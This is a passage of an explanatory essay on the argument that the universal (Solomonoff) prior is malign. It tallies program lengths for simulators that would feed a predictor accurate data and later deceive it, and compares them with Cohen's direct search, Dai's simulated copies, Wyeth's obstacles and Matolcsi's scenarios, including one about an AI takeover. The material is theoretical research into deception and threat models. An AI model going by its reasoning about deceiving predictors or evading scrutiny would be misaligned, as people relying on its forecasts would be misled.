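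### How much the simulators save by being selective

A reply in the discussion of Mikulik's essay gave a hypothetical example in which one string in a quadrillion is important to influence. Ignoring the rest would then save log₂(10^15) ≈ 50 bits.

Another commenter suspected that the ordinary program could make the same saving. They argued that if predicting a string is commonly useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should give a short way to compute the string without any agents. The reply was that a robot's reliance on a camera makes the camera important without making it easier to describe. The ordinary program would need a definition of importance to benefit, whereas the simulators can work out what is important to them.

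*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds a saving from the choice of universal machine. Simulators have little influence over a predictor whose machine makes their universe long to describe, so they can ignore such predictors. Xu guesses that only one in a million to one in a billion universes use a favourable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Christiano gives a similar figure in a story about a civilisation whose physics is a Turing machine, where perhaps one civilisation in a million bases its prior on something equivalent to Turing machines. Xu also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40.

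Adding these to the 50 bits from the earlier example would count the saving from ignoring unimportant predictions twice. The next table avoids this by applying the quadrillion figure first and then only Xu's figure for the machine. The table's starting number is an assumption.

| Data streams the simulators consider | Number | Bits to single out one |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10^30 | 100 |
| Only the important ones (one in 10^15) | 10^15 | 50 |
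| Also a favourable machine (one in a million) | 10^9 | 30 |
| Also a favourable machine (one in a billion) | 10^6 | 20 |

The last column already includes the savings. If M is the number of targets left after the simulators have narrowed the list, we shouldn't subtract the savings from log₂(M) again.

Xu suggests that a predictor could try to remove the saving from a favourable machine by letting precise historical data determine which universal machine it uses. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history to learn which machine it is. Those that can't would have to spread their effort over predictors with many different machines, and would lose the saving of 20 to 30 bits. This fails if some simulators can do the calculation, or if civilisations that favour different machines coordinate.

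### Our universe among the others

We can't determine M from any of these figures. There may be infinitely many universes with predictors in them, in which case the simulators can't treat them all equally. The description length of choosing whose data to send then depends on what share of their attention the simulators give our universe and how they divide it among the predictions made here.

If the simulators favour universes with short descriptions, Cohen's cancellation applies to the laws of physics. In the earlier example, simpler physics gave simulators in the Game of Life a 404-bit advantage. Their own universe probably contains important predictors too. If they divide their attention according to the same description lengths, our universe gets at most 2^−404 times as much as theirs. Specifying our data then takes at least 404 bits, which cancels the whole advantage from simpler physics.

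The advantage from a shorter reading rule remains. If the simulators care equally about a million predictions in our universe, choosing one takes 20 bits, compared with roughly 323 bits for the camera's reading rule. Christiano's formula therefore works well for choosing a prediction within a universe, while Cohen's objection is strongest when the simulators must choose the universe.

Christiano's simulators can consider more than description length when dividing their attention. They sample civilisations that use a universal prior, then give more weight to those whose prior favours the simulators' universe and whose decisions are more valuable to influence. They might regard the predictor's universe as more meaningful than their own. Christiano also thought they could use a better measure of which universes matter than program length in a particular language. Cohen accepted this for the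 sake of argument, but noted that a direct search could use the same measure. Any such preference for our universe would reduce the description length needed to choose whose data to send, but neither Christiano nor Cohen estimated by how much.

A reviewer of Xu's essay asked how many universes full of would-be manipulators have programs below a given length, and how many people who make decisions with the prior live in universes with programs below some other length. Nobody in the discussion supplied either number. The reviewer added that both groups need universes that allow huge computations, so they might even live in the same ones.

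### Xu's megabyte

Xu also gives a much larger figure, based on what the predictor observes before an important decision. Those observations will show that somebody is using the universal prior, that the decision is important and that the prior uses a particular machine. Many programs simulate no universe, many universes have no observers, and few observers make important decisions based on this version of the prior. Xu concludes that the observations contain at least a megabyte (8 million bits) of information, and that every program still consistent with them is at least that long. Specifying the simulators' universe takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes, which would leave about a million bytes for specifying simulators who care about this particular decision.

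A short program can print a megabyte of data if the data have a short explanation, so this conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the data. Hutter guessed that the laws of physics take 16,000 bits. Even with a few thousand more for the initial conditions and the reading rule, the ordinary program would be hundreds of times shorter than a megabyte. If the data contain millions of bits of pure noise, both programs have to encode the noise, so it doesn't increase the number of bits available for describing the simulators.

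Xu's list of conditions doesn't add up to a megabyte either. A megabyte is 8 million bits, so the fractions of programs, universes and decisions that meet the conditions would have to multiply to 2^−8,000,000. Xu's guesses for a favourable machine and an important decision contribute at most 40 bits, or 5 bytes, so the other conditions would have to supply almost all of the megabyte.

Xu acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" without explaining them. One is that the universal prior measures the information in a string by the combined weight of the programs that print it, so if a short simulator program prints the camera data, the data contain little information. We therefore have to know how long the programs are before we can say how much information the data contain, and the megabyte can't be evidence about their lengths. The number of bits available to the simulators is the length of the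 ordinary program, whatever that turns out to be.

### Can simulators find out what to send?

All these calculations assume that the simulators can work out the data of the predictor they choose. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, an essay by nostalgebraist, questions this. No program can compute the universal prior, and everything the simulators do happens inside a program, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the prior exactly. They can study only predictors who approximate it. But a practical approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe first is extremely slow. The essay concludes that simulators can influence the universal prior but can't understand it well enough to use that influence, and that they may be unable to influence the faster approximations they can understand.

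Timing is also a problem. Suppose a program reads the channel at step T of the simulators' universe. A predictor who approximates the prior by running programs has to run this one for T steps to see its output. Simulators who imitate that predictor step by step need more than T steps of their own, so the program will have already read the channel by the time their simulation reaches that reading.

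The simulators might be able to reason about the outcome instead of simulating it. According to nostalgebraist, this could be enough to find a channel, because a program will probably reuse a channel it has used before. Working out what to send is much harder, since the simulators have to forecast events in the predictor's world, perhaps very far ahead.

Even small uncertainty adds up over a long string. Suppose the ordinary program gets every bit right, while the simulators can forecast each bit with only 99 percent confidence. They lose log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits per bit of data, or about 14,500 bits over a million. That is far more than they save by ignoring unimportant predictors, so they need an almost exact simulation of everything that affects the recording. Xu mentions the related difficulty that the calculation takes more computation if using the prior depends on precise historical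 details.

The objection is weaker for data recorded before the predictions affect anything, because the simulators can run the camera's universe up to that point without running the predictor's calculation. Afterwards, the camera may record the results of decisions based on the predictions, and then the simulators need to know what the predictor concluded.

One commenter replied that people often understand a selection process without being able to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials will trust, and exploit them, without building a copy of the government. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same, so the expert has to reason about all ten. The first commenter answered that this is an ordinary game with simultaneous moves, which some people play better than others. Another reply was that the predictor need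 not run the programs. If it reaches conclusions about the prior by reasoning instead, the simulators can simulate that reasoning, which removes the timing problem.

The discussion then turned to whether we may ignore the errors in an approximation. The first commenter thought we could assume that competent simulators approximate the prior well, as theorists often do with idealised models. Nostalgebraist replied that when air flows around a wing, a thin layer next to the surface behaves differently from the rest, and a model without that layer gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. In the predictor's case, its approximation contains simulators with a cruder approximation of the predictor, which in turn contains cruder simulators. If each level added an error of one part in a thousand, a thousand levels could make the result useless.

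The commenter answered that crude inner layers often do little harm. A chess program can play well while treating moves far ahead as random, even though its opponent is also thinking ahead. The commenter also pointed to reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the device. When giving any definite answer would make that answer false, the device answers at random.

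Someone else worried that with such a device the simulators could send only noise, because their message and its answer depend on each other, much as the only stable strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play at random. The commenter replied that if only two of 2^100 possible messages are stable, the device has already supplied 99 of the 100 bits, so choosing between the two would add one bit to the hypothesis's description length. If every message were stable, the choice would add all 100 bits. The critic wanted a formal model before accepting either answer, and nobody in the discussion had one.

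## Adding up the bits

The simulators have other rivals besides the ordinary program. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a few tens of bits might be enough to specify the simulators, so any other competitor would have to be about as short. It would also have to exclude unimportant data streams, as the simulators do. Cohen's search for important predictions meets both conditions without simulators.

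### A direct search for important predictions

Cohen's direct-search program consists of instructions for what the simulators do when they choose whose data to send:

1. It runs possible universes, each with the weight it has in the universal prior.
2. In each universe, it looks for someone who uses the universal prior to make an important decision.
3. It picks one of the data streams that these predictors receive, with probability proportional to the stream's weight in the universal prior, and prints it.

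The universal prior already contains this program. If the program picks the camera data, it goes on printing what the camera records, since it has no step at which the output becomes false. A predictor who gives it most of the weight therefore gets good forecasts.

Both the simulators and the direct search have to single out the camera from the other important data streams. This takes the same number of bits in each program, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Cohen reduced the question to whether these streams are described more briefly by a definition of importance or by "that thing consequentialists sometimes output". The word "sometimes" takes bits too, because most civilisations may not output such streams.

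Christiano anticipated a rival like this in his 2016 post. A program that refers to the universal prior needs an interpreter for the language that prior uses to measure length, and Christiano thought that even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes written in the same language. Cohen replied that the simulators face the same overhead, because they can live only in universes that support universal computation. Universes that organise themselves into simple computations should therefore be at least as common as those that organise themselves into simple life.

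Cohen's reply is weak for this computation because a universe can support every computation without anything in it running a search for important predictions. Simulators would run such a search because they want influence, but a universe without agents has no comparable process to assemble one. If a programmer writes the search out instead, the interpreter's full length counts toward the description length. That length depends heavily on the language. In Python, the exec command serves as the interpreter and takes only a few characters. For a language without such a command, a rough comparison is the 134-bit table of the smallest known Turing machine that can compute anything on a blank background.

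The program also has to define an important prediction. A reply in the discussion of Mikulik's essay pointed out that the definition can't easily spell out the universal prior, because there are too many languages in which a predictor might define it. The program would have to refer to whichever version the people in the simulated universe use. But Xu estimates that simulators save 20 to 30 bits by concentrating on predictors with a favourable machine, and the program loses that saving if it prints data for predictors with every kind of machine.

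Nobody in a computable universe can use the exact prior, so the program also needs a criterion for which approximations count. Simulators need one too, but they can work it out while their universe runs, so it adds nothing to their program's length.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen estimated the number of bits for each thing that has to go right for the simulators, and for the direct search as a whole:

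| What the program has to specify | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| The agents make good guesses about a channel they can control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to send data from important predictions | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to deceive later | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | 47 to 277 |
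| Direct search | 30 | 18 to 100 |

The totals are sums of Cohen's figures. The direct search is 66 bits shorter, which gives it odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1 over deceptive simulators.

Each range is Cohen's 50 percent range for where the best guess would end up after an hour of thinking alone and writing down the reasoning. The ranges aren't limits on the true values. Cohen left out the bits a program needs to get past trivial outputs, such as an endless row of 0s. Those bits belong in both the first and last rows, so omitting them doesn't change the difference.

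The first three rows add up to 76 bits and cover roughly the same parts of the program as Xu's 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Even with the omitted bits included, Cohen, the critic, may have estimated a shorter program for the simulators than Xu did.

The two total ranges overlap between 47 and 100 bits, so the simulators could have the lower total if their rows are near the bottom of their ranges and the direct search is near the top. But Cohen described the ranges as "fairly correlated". A clumsy programming language, for example, would make every part longer. If every row is at its low end, the direct search takes 29 fewer bits than the simulators, and if every row is at its high end, it takes 177 fewer. The overlap therefore makes a lower total for the simulators look more likely than Cohen's estimates imply.

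Christiano asked whether the 40 bits were for the simplest channel that an advanced civilisation could control with modest resources. Cohen answered that a merely controllable channel might take only 1 to 5 bits, depending on the definition. The rest of the 40 bits was for successful control, which requires the program to read the channel the way the simulators expect. Cohen then lowered the estimate to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60. This reduces the simulators' total to 81 bits, with a range of 44 to 187, and the direct search's lead to 51 bits.

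The two rows for the simulators' decisions add up to 20 bits, which means about one civilisation in a million tries to influence predictors. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low "but not totally indefensible", and thought it depended on how many resources the influence takes. He also asked why Cohen had separated the two decisions, since a civilisation that wants to influence predictors would presumably make both.

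Cohen separated them because some civilisations might send accurate data only to survive, believing that a wrong bit would end their world. The 5 bits mean that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to influence their output have this motive. Christiano had already rejected this belief, and if the simulators agree with him, the row should be close to zero.

Those 5 bits are enough to keep the simulators from controlling the forecast. Suppose that 31 out of 32 civilisations sending the camera data never deceive anyone. When the other one starts to send false bits, the honest ones have matched the data just as well and outweigh it 31 to 1. The false forecast then gets at most about 3 percent of the weight, even if no other program competes. The simulators can control the forecast only if most of those who send the data intend to deceive and agree on the false bit.

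### A search for engineered patterns

Christiano proposed replacing the first three rows with a different simulator program. This program also searches many possible universes, but it looks for a pattern that a civilisation could engineer to influence the prior, and prints the data it finds there, so it doesn't have to specify a particular universe, delay or channel.

The two programs now differ mainly in the test they apply to each universe. Both run many universes, so both need the interpreter that Christiano originally counted against the direct search. Cohen agreed that the new program would be much shorter than the first three rows, because picking something out directly generally takes fewer bits than specifying the natural process that leads to it.

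Cohen wanted the proposal's program to look for patterns that seem to have been engineered, rather than patterns that can be engineered. If the program searched for the highest-energy event in each universe, for example, it might print useless data for most of them, because that event may be natural. Testing for deliberate work avoids this problem, but it makes the test more like the direct search's, since the universes with important predictions are plausibly the ones with civilisations.

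If a universe has more than one beacon, a rule for combining or ranking them adds code. Picking a beacon at random needs little code, but if only one in a thousand carries a predictor's data and the rest are monuments or signals to neighbours, the random choice adds about 10 bits. Ranking beacons by size would also need little code, but it would give every civilisation that wants influence a reason to build the largest.

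Cohen guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Whether such a small difference matters depends on whether the 20 bits for the simulators' decisions still count. Christiano argued that the new program can largely avoid the 15 bits for deciding to send data. If only one civilisation in 33,000 builds a beacon, a search for beacons skips the others, so their inaction adds no bits.

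This is right if hardly anything else passes the test. Otherwise, the relevant fraction is the share of detected patterns that carry data from important predictions, which could be larger or smaller than the share of civilisations that decide to send them. A very simple test takes fewer bits to encode but detects more natural objects and unrelated structures.

### Which estimate decides the winner

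The next table changes Cohen's original estimates within the ranges that Cohen gave, without Christiano's new program:

| Change | Simulators | Direct search | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 30 | direct search by 66 |
| Channel at its low end | 74 | 30 | direct search by 44 |
| Any other simulator row at its low end | 88 to 92 | 30 | direct search by 58 to 62 |
| All simulator rows at their low ends | 47 | 30 | direct search by 17 |
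| Direct search at its high end | 96 | 100 | simulators by 4 |
| Direct search at its high end, channel revised to 25 | 81 | 100 | simulators by 19 |

The channel has the widest range, but no change to the simulators' rows reverses the result, even when all five are at their low ends. Changing the direct search's length can reverse it alone, and that length is the least supported estimate. Cohen wrote "I don't know how to encode this" and presumed that a short encoding exists because the concept is fairly simple.

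A concept that people can state in a sentence may still need a lot of code. The direct search has to recognise a predictor among particles and fields and turn the predictor's data into bits. The ledger for the camera allowed 80 bits for recognising stars, planets and devices and 100 bits for decoding. If the direct search needs as many bits for its own versions of these tasks, it takes at least 180 bits, at least 84 more than Cohen's 96-bit simulators.

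The 180 bits for recognition and decoding in the camera's reading rule are also a guess. Anyone who thinks 30 bits are enough for the direct search should probably lower that figure too. If it were also 30 bits, the camera's reading rule would take 173 bits instead of 323, and the ordinary program would do better against the simulators.

With Christiano's new program, the length of the direct search stops mattering, because the two searches share most of their code. The result depends on how much shorter the test for engineered patterns is, and on how many bits the simulators' decisions still add:

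| Search for patterns is shorter by | Decisions add 20 bits | Decisions add 5 bits | Decisions add 0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | direct search by 20 | direct search by 5 | equal |
| 8 bits | direct search by 12 | simulators by 3 | simulators by 8 |
| 15 bits | direct search by 5 | simulators by 10 | simulators by 15 |

The first column keeps both of Cohen's estimates for the decisions, and the direct search is shorter in every case. The second column drops the 15 bits for deciding to send data. Deceptive simulators can then outweigh the direct search, but honest simulators outweigh them, so the false forecast gets only about 3 percent of the weight. The last column assumes that almost every beacon carries a predictor's data and almost every sender intends to deceive. Simulators with an 8-bit advantage then have about 99.6 percent of the weight, if they all want the same false forecast.

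If the search for important predictions turned out to be shorter, the direct search would win in all three columns. So for two programs this similar, the winner depends on the estimate of how often civilisations that leave detectable patterns are trying to deceive predictors. That frequency depends on the civilisations' motives, which can't be determined from either search's code.

### Counting simulators and predictors

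A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked for two counts, the number of simulators and the number of people who use the prior. The reviewer compares this to counting pigeons and holes, which is hard to do in a verbal argument. The reviewer doubts that Christiano's argument holds up, and objects that none of the counterarguments Xu discusses addresses the two counts. The reviewer would be interested in even rough estimates, or in examples of the problems with making them.

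The counts have to be weighted by program length. Let s be the share of the universal prior's weight in programs whose output simulators use to send data from important predictions. Let u be the share in ordinary programs for those same data. If the simulators send each data stream in proportion to its weight, then for every stream

> odds for the simulators over the ordinary program = s to u

A thousand civilisations with 100-bit programs count for less than one with an 80-bit program. The number of predictors alone doesn't determine u, because a universe with a billion important predictors contributes little if the reading rule for each one is very long.

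In 2016 Christiano guessed that s is more than one in a million or one in a billion among programs that print anything interesting. Those thresholds correspond to about 20 and 30 bits. He thought u was probably much smaller but didn't give a figure. Cohen's table implies 96 bits for the simulators who deceive.

A rough value for u can come from the ledger. Suppose that the predictor's universe takes 18 bits, like the simulators' universe in Cohen's table, and contains a million important data streams, each with a 323-bit reading rule. The ordinary programs for these streams then have a combined weight of

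> 10^6 × 2^−(18 + 323) ≈ 2^−321

On these numbers, simulators at 96 bits outweigh the ordinary programs by 225 bits. Other universes also contain predictors, but the weights of all universes add up to at most one. If the other universes have equally long reading rules and, on average, at most as many important streams, including them can raise u by at most 18 bits, so the simulators still lead by at least 207. The direct search, at 30 bits, would outweigh the simulators by another 66 bits. The ordinary programs would catch up only if reading rules were much shorter than the ledger's estimate, or if a typical universe contained a far greater number of important data streams.

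If simulators and predictors live in the same universes, as the reviewer suspects, the comparison wouldn't change much. Describing the universe would take the same number of bits on both sides. That would leave 78 bits for Cohen's other four rows, against the 303 bits that remain for the ordinary programs once the million streams are added together.

Deciding who counts as a predictor is harder. A comment on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* suggests approximating the prior by running every program shorter than some length for a fixed number of steps. Another comment there considers slow programs that simulate a universe and print a message left by its inhabitants. On our computers, these programs would contribute exactly zero to the approximation because none would finish. A predictor in a universe with far more computing power could run them, and the messages would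 affect its forecasts.

The step limit matters more here than the length limit. A commenter on Xu's essay imagined each atom in the universe checking one program per Planck time, the shortest meaningful interval in current physics, until the last stars and black holes are gone. That would cover about 2^800 programs, or all those up to roughly 800 bits. The simulator program, the direct search and the ordinary program are all under 800 bits on the estimates above, but each has to simulate at least one whole universe, which takes far longer than one step. Predictors in a universe like ours therefore count only if they reason about these programs without running them.

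## When the whole world is simulated

Simulators could also influence a predictor without a channel that only emits bits. They could build copies of the predictor's whole world, each with its own camera, engineer and predictor, and leave them alone until an important decision. A program that runs the simulators' universe and reads the camera inside a copy prints the same data as the ordinary program until the simulators change something in that copy.

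A channel needs very little decoding, but the simulators have to guess which reading rules take bits from it. If they build physical copies under the same laws, they don't have to guess, because any rule that can read the real camera can also read its duplicate. But that rule needs just as much decoding as the one in the ordinary program. Of the 323 bits in the ledger for a camera, only the 78 for the star and the planet would differ much between the two programs.

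### Dai's comparison

Wyeth at first rejected the argument. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, a 2025 essay defending a theoretical agent that predicts with the universal prior, he wrote that the hypothesis of being in a simulation seemed "a pure complexity penalty" unless it helped explain the observations. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied by comparing program lengths, and Wyeth later quoted this comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

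Dai supposes that both universes are deterministic and have the same laws, but may start differently. The simulators have colonised theirs and can run a trillion copies of the predictor's world at once. Dai imagines each copy as a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The shortest programs then have these lengths:

> L(real world) = K(laws) + K(predictor's initial conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to the planet)

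> L(copy) = K(laws) + K(simulators' initial conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to the copy)

The first terms are identical. Each second term describes a starting state that leads to a civilisation, and there is no obvious reason for one to be much longer. Each pointer picks out one place in a universe. The simulators' technology and plans again need no separate code. Dai concludes that each copy has roughly the same weight as the real world.

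The match would be even closer if the simulators were distant descendants of the predictor's civilisation. One commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested that such descendants could reuse the records of what the predictor saw. Both programs would then have the same initial conditions as well as the same laws, and only the pointers would differ.

### The value of a trillion copies

A trillion equally simple copies shorten the effective pointer by log₂(10^12) ≈ 40 bits. If an arbitrary planet takes 78 bits to specify in either universe, specifying any one of the copies, no matter which, takes about 38. Together, the copies then outweigh the real world by about a trillion to one.

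A larger universe can cancel this advantage. If the simulators' universe has a trillion times as many planets, specifying an arbitrary one takes 118 bits, and the trillion copies only bring this back down to 78. If it has a quadrillion times as many, the copies need 10 more bits than the real world.

Someone replied in the discussion of Wyeth's essay that a civilisation certainly doesn't get a trillion times the weight by running a trillion copies instead of one. This is right if the single copy would have a short address. A copy with a 20-bit address outweighs a trillion copies with 118-bit addresses by 58 bits, so adding them would make almost no difference. The full factor of a trillion applies only when all the addresses are about equally long.

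Dai also assumes that civilisations like the predictor's are fairly likely to become simulators, and expects the number of copies to more than make up for the civilisations that don't. If only one in a million becomes a simulator, the 40-bit advantage shrinks to 20 bits.

### Which world to copy

The simulators also have to choose which worlds to copy. If they divide a trillion copies equally among M worlds, the advantage falls to 40 − log₂(M) bits, which is zero when M is a trillion.

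The same problem came up in the discussion of Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The essay proposes that if humanity survives, it should simulate worlds in which an AI takes over, and reward the AIs that spare the humans there. An AI in the real world, unsure whether it is in one of these simulations, would then have a reason to spare people too. The commenter dxu objected that a program for a simulated AI must do everything the program for a real one does, and also find the simulation. The simulation would probably run much later, when quantum physics has split the universe into exponentially more branches, many of them without a civilisation interested in running it.

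Matolcsi replied that the two pointers seem "equally long". One specifies a branch, the Earth, and the AI's place and time, while the other specifies a branch, the planet where the simulation runs, and the AI's place and time inside the simulation. The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares agreed for the case where the simulators had only one simulation to run, but argued that if they had 2^N to choose from, the program would need N more bits.

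Matolcsi had already argued that these bits count equally under both hypotheses, because an AI that can't tell real histories from simulated ones finds the accidental details of its world just as surprising either way. Soares compared the situation to a gas that starts compressed in one corner of a chamber and spreads out. Far more arrangements of particles look like a spread-out gas than could have come from that corner. Simulators who start with a plausible-looking present would likewise spread their copies over far too many worlds, so they would have to start close to the Big Bang.

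Only the difference between the two frequencies adds to the length of the simulators' program. Suppose physics produces the predictor's history with probability 2^−1000 and the simulators produce it with probability 2^−1030. Both programs need 1,000 bits to specify the history, and the simulators' program needs 30 more. If the simulators run the right physics from the beginning, or watch life evolve on real planets as Matolcsi suggests, the difference could be close to zero. Soares's objection is much stronger against simulators who take shortcuts.

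### The simulators' physics against a pointer

Wyeth considers simulators whose laws may differ from the predictor's. Their program describes their own physics and then picks out a simulation with the predictor's laws. If they simulate universes in proportion to their weight in the universal prior, picking out those laws takes as many bits as writing them into the ordinary program, so they cancel. This leaves

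> D ≈ K(reading rule for the camera) − K(simulators' physics) − K(choice of decision maker)

minus whatever the program needs to find and read the simulation. Wyeth therefore reduces the question to whether the simulators' physics is more complicated than a pointer to the predictor. He first thought that the simulators' program gained nothing, since it also has to specify the planet, but simulators can skip the lifeless ones.

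The camera's reading rule takes 323 bits. Subtracting 96 bits for the Game of Life and its starting pattern, and 20 bits for choosing one of a million decision makers, gives a D of 207 bits, before counting the bits needed to find and read the simulation.

Wyeth's reason for thinking that the pointer can't take many more bits than the simulators' physics was that this physics makes intelligence short to describe. An ordinary program could include their physics just to get this concept, and then use it to find the predictor. Its reading rule would then need at most

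> K(simulators' physics) + K(test for intelligence, given that physics) + K(choice of decision maker)

Substituting this into the formula for D shows that the simulators' lead is at most the length of the test, provided the test also handles the decoding. If the test takes 30 bits, the reading rule takes at most 146 bits instead of 323, and the lead is at most 30 bits. But if the test takes 200 bits, because it has to work in a different physics, Wyeth's limit hardly reduces the 207-bit lead.

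### The moment of intervention

A copy that never departs from the real world gives accurate forecasts, so the simulators have to change it at some point. Wyeth adds a pointer to this moment. The hypothesis that the predictor lives in a copy then becomes a mixture of hypotheses, one for each possible moment of intervention. The hypothesis for moment t has a share of roughly 2^−K(t).

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a similar formula for a simpler case. After n identical observations, the probability that the next one differs is 2^−K(n) under the universal prior, up to a constant factor. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula for repeated trials, gives 1/(n + 2), which falls smoothly as n grows. Under the universal prior, a change is more likely when n has a short description. After 2^20 observations, the probability of a change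 might be 2^−12, while for most nearby values of n it would be below 2^−20.

Moments with short descriptions become rarer as the recording gets longer. There are fewer than 2,048 descriptions of at most 10 bits, so they can pick out at most about one in 500 positions in a million-bit recording, and one in 500,000 in a billion-bit recording. Wyeth concludes that the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a copy that simulators will change. He doesn't think this refutes the argument, because description lengths grow so slowly that the possibility of an intervention could still influence the predictor for many years, particularly around important decisions.

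How fast the predictor learns this depends on how the simulators spread out their interventions. Suppose their copies start with a 40-bit lead, and they change half of the remaining copies at each important decision. Every decision that passes without a change halves the copies' weight, so the lead lasts for 40 decisions. For most of that time, the predictor gives the false forecast a probability of about one half. If the simulators change only one copy in a thousand each time, the lead lasts for about 28,000 decisions, but the false forecast's probability never exceeds a tenth of a percent. Even a huge lead over the ordinary program therefore doesn't give the simulators control of a particular decision, because the copies they plan to change later predict the truth in the meantime.

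Dai suggested that simulators could stop a copy soon after changing it and use the computing power to run a new one, based on a world they haven't touched. He argued that the copies' combined weight would then never fall relative to the real world's. But this only keeps the number of running copies constant. The programs that read the later copies were in the prior from the start, and each uneventful decision permanently rules out some of the simulators' programs. If the simulators run a billion batches of equal weight, each uneventful decision removes only a billionth of the original total, but the false forecast also starts with only a billionth of the weight.

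The new copies also begin partway through history. A program that reads one must first get the earlier camera data from records inside the copy, since it has to print the whole recording.

### Wyeth's list of obstacles

Wyeth lists six requirements for the simulators' universe:

- Its description must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there, without a definition of intelligence in the program.
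- Life must probably evolve fairly quickly.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with simulators elsewhere. None of them can compute the universal prior exactly, which may make it hard for them to reason about one another.

The predictor's universe must be computable and preferably simple, because otherwise the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. The predictor must also be able to reason about the simulators, at least approximately.

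The first requirement adds bits through the length of the laws, and we can treat the other five as probabilities. If each has a one in ten chance, given the ones before it, they add about 17 bits, less than half of the 40 bits that a trillion equally simple copies save. But if only one civilisation in a trillion cares enough to act, that alone cancels the 40 bits. Wyeth gives no probabilities. He judges that even if the simulators meet every requirement, they don't drastically outweigh the alternatives at first, and they lose weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

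One commenter objected that living in a simulation reveals nothing about the simulators' values, since simulators could want anything. Wyeth replied that if only one universe contains simulators, the universal prior will predict their values, and if there are several, their values might still favor similar outcomes. When they don't, the false forecasts compete. If two equally weighted groups wanted opposite outcomes, the predictor would give each outcome even odds.

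The debate seems to have moved little since then. LessWrong's index of these arguments, last edited in February 2026, lists no essay newer than Wyeth's April 2025 one. *Legitimate Deliberation*, a November 2025 essay about what would justify trusting an AI's reasoning, mentions the arguments only as evidence that the choice of universal machine can matter.

### The argument without the universal prior

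Two months after the exchange with Soares, David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argued that Christiano's conclusion hardly depends on the universal prior. In his example, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent predictor whether its president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with an alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. The predictor reasons that for every real decision like this, other civilisations may run millions of low-compute simulations containing only the predictor and its observations. It concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations. It also concludes that the simulators probably share the aliens' values and will show it an approving president if it recommends giving in. It therefore forecasts approval for giving in, even though going to war would have turned out better in the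 real world.

If the number of observers is finite and each counts equally, the bit count reduces to

> lead = log₂(average number of copies per original)

If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million copies of each important decision, the average is a thousand copies per civilisation and the lead is 10 bits. The lengths of the laws and the reading rules no longer matter. Matolcsi thinks it is basically irrelevant whether life can arise in a very simple Turing machine, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. The argument then depends on how many simulations civilisations run and why.

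With infinitely many originals and copies, the average is undefined until we give the observers weights. The universal prior provides weights, but they depend on the pointers again, so the number of copies no longer settles the question. Matolcsi finds it "very wacky" to weight moments by their description length. A friend who accepts the idea told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited our souls, because it made our experiences easier to point to.

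Before changing his mind about Christiano's argument, Wyeth called this a correct generalisation but didn't believe the reasoning applied to universal prediction. He warned that it is easy to miscalculate description lengths by intuition, and added that nobody had made the original argument mathematically rigorous either.

Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake in the story is asking for a probability instead of the expected value of each choice. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. Suppose there are 2^40 copies for each original, but the real decision affects 2^50 times as many resources as a simulated one. The copies are favored by 40 bits in probability, but the real world is favored by 10 bits once we weight each case by the resources affected. This weighting doesn't change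 the predictor's forecast, so whoever acts on the forecast has to do it separately.

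## What happens when reading rules are made cheap

The simulators lead by 200 bits or more in the estimates so far, mainly because the camera's reading rule takes 323 bits. If the designers of a predictor could make that rule short, the ordinary program should close all or nearly all of that gap.

### Giving away the predictor's own code

One way to shorten reading rules came up in a comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. The designers would let every hypothesis refer to the predictor's source code in only a few bits. A program could then simulate a universe and look for the place where this code is running. Normally the program would have to contain the code, which might be millions of bits long. The commenter thought the designers could perhaps supply models of physics, or even the bridge rules,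 in the same way.

In the bit count for the camera, picking out the star, the planet, the device and the starting time took 143 bits. If the source code adds nothing to the program's length, the program needs only enough bits to choose among the places where the code runs. It needs no bits if there is one such place, and 20 if the manufacturer has sold a million identical machines.

The program still needs a test for whether a lump of matter is running a given piece of code. A good test would also do the decoding, because it must identify which physical states are the code's inputs. If the test takes 150 bits, the reading rule shrinks from 323 bits to about 150. If the designers also supply the test, perhaps 10 bits remain.

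The commenter meant this repair only to bring the true hypothesis into the same range as the false ones. A second mechanism would then have to handle their remaining disagreement.

The repair can't work for the exact universal prior. Kosoy points out in the AXRP interview that AIXI, the theoretical agent that predicts with this prior, has infinitely long source code because no program can compute what it does. A hypothesis that refers to AIXI's code would be infinitely long too. Only predictors that approximate the prior have finite code that a hypothesis could refer to.

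### Replicas run the same code

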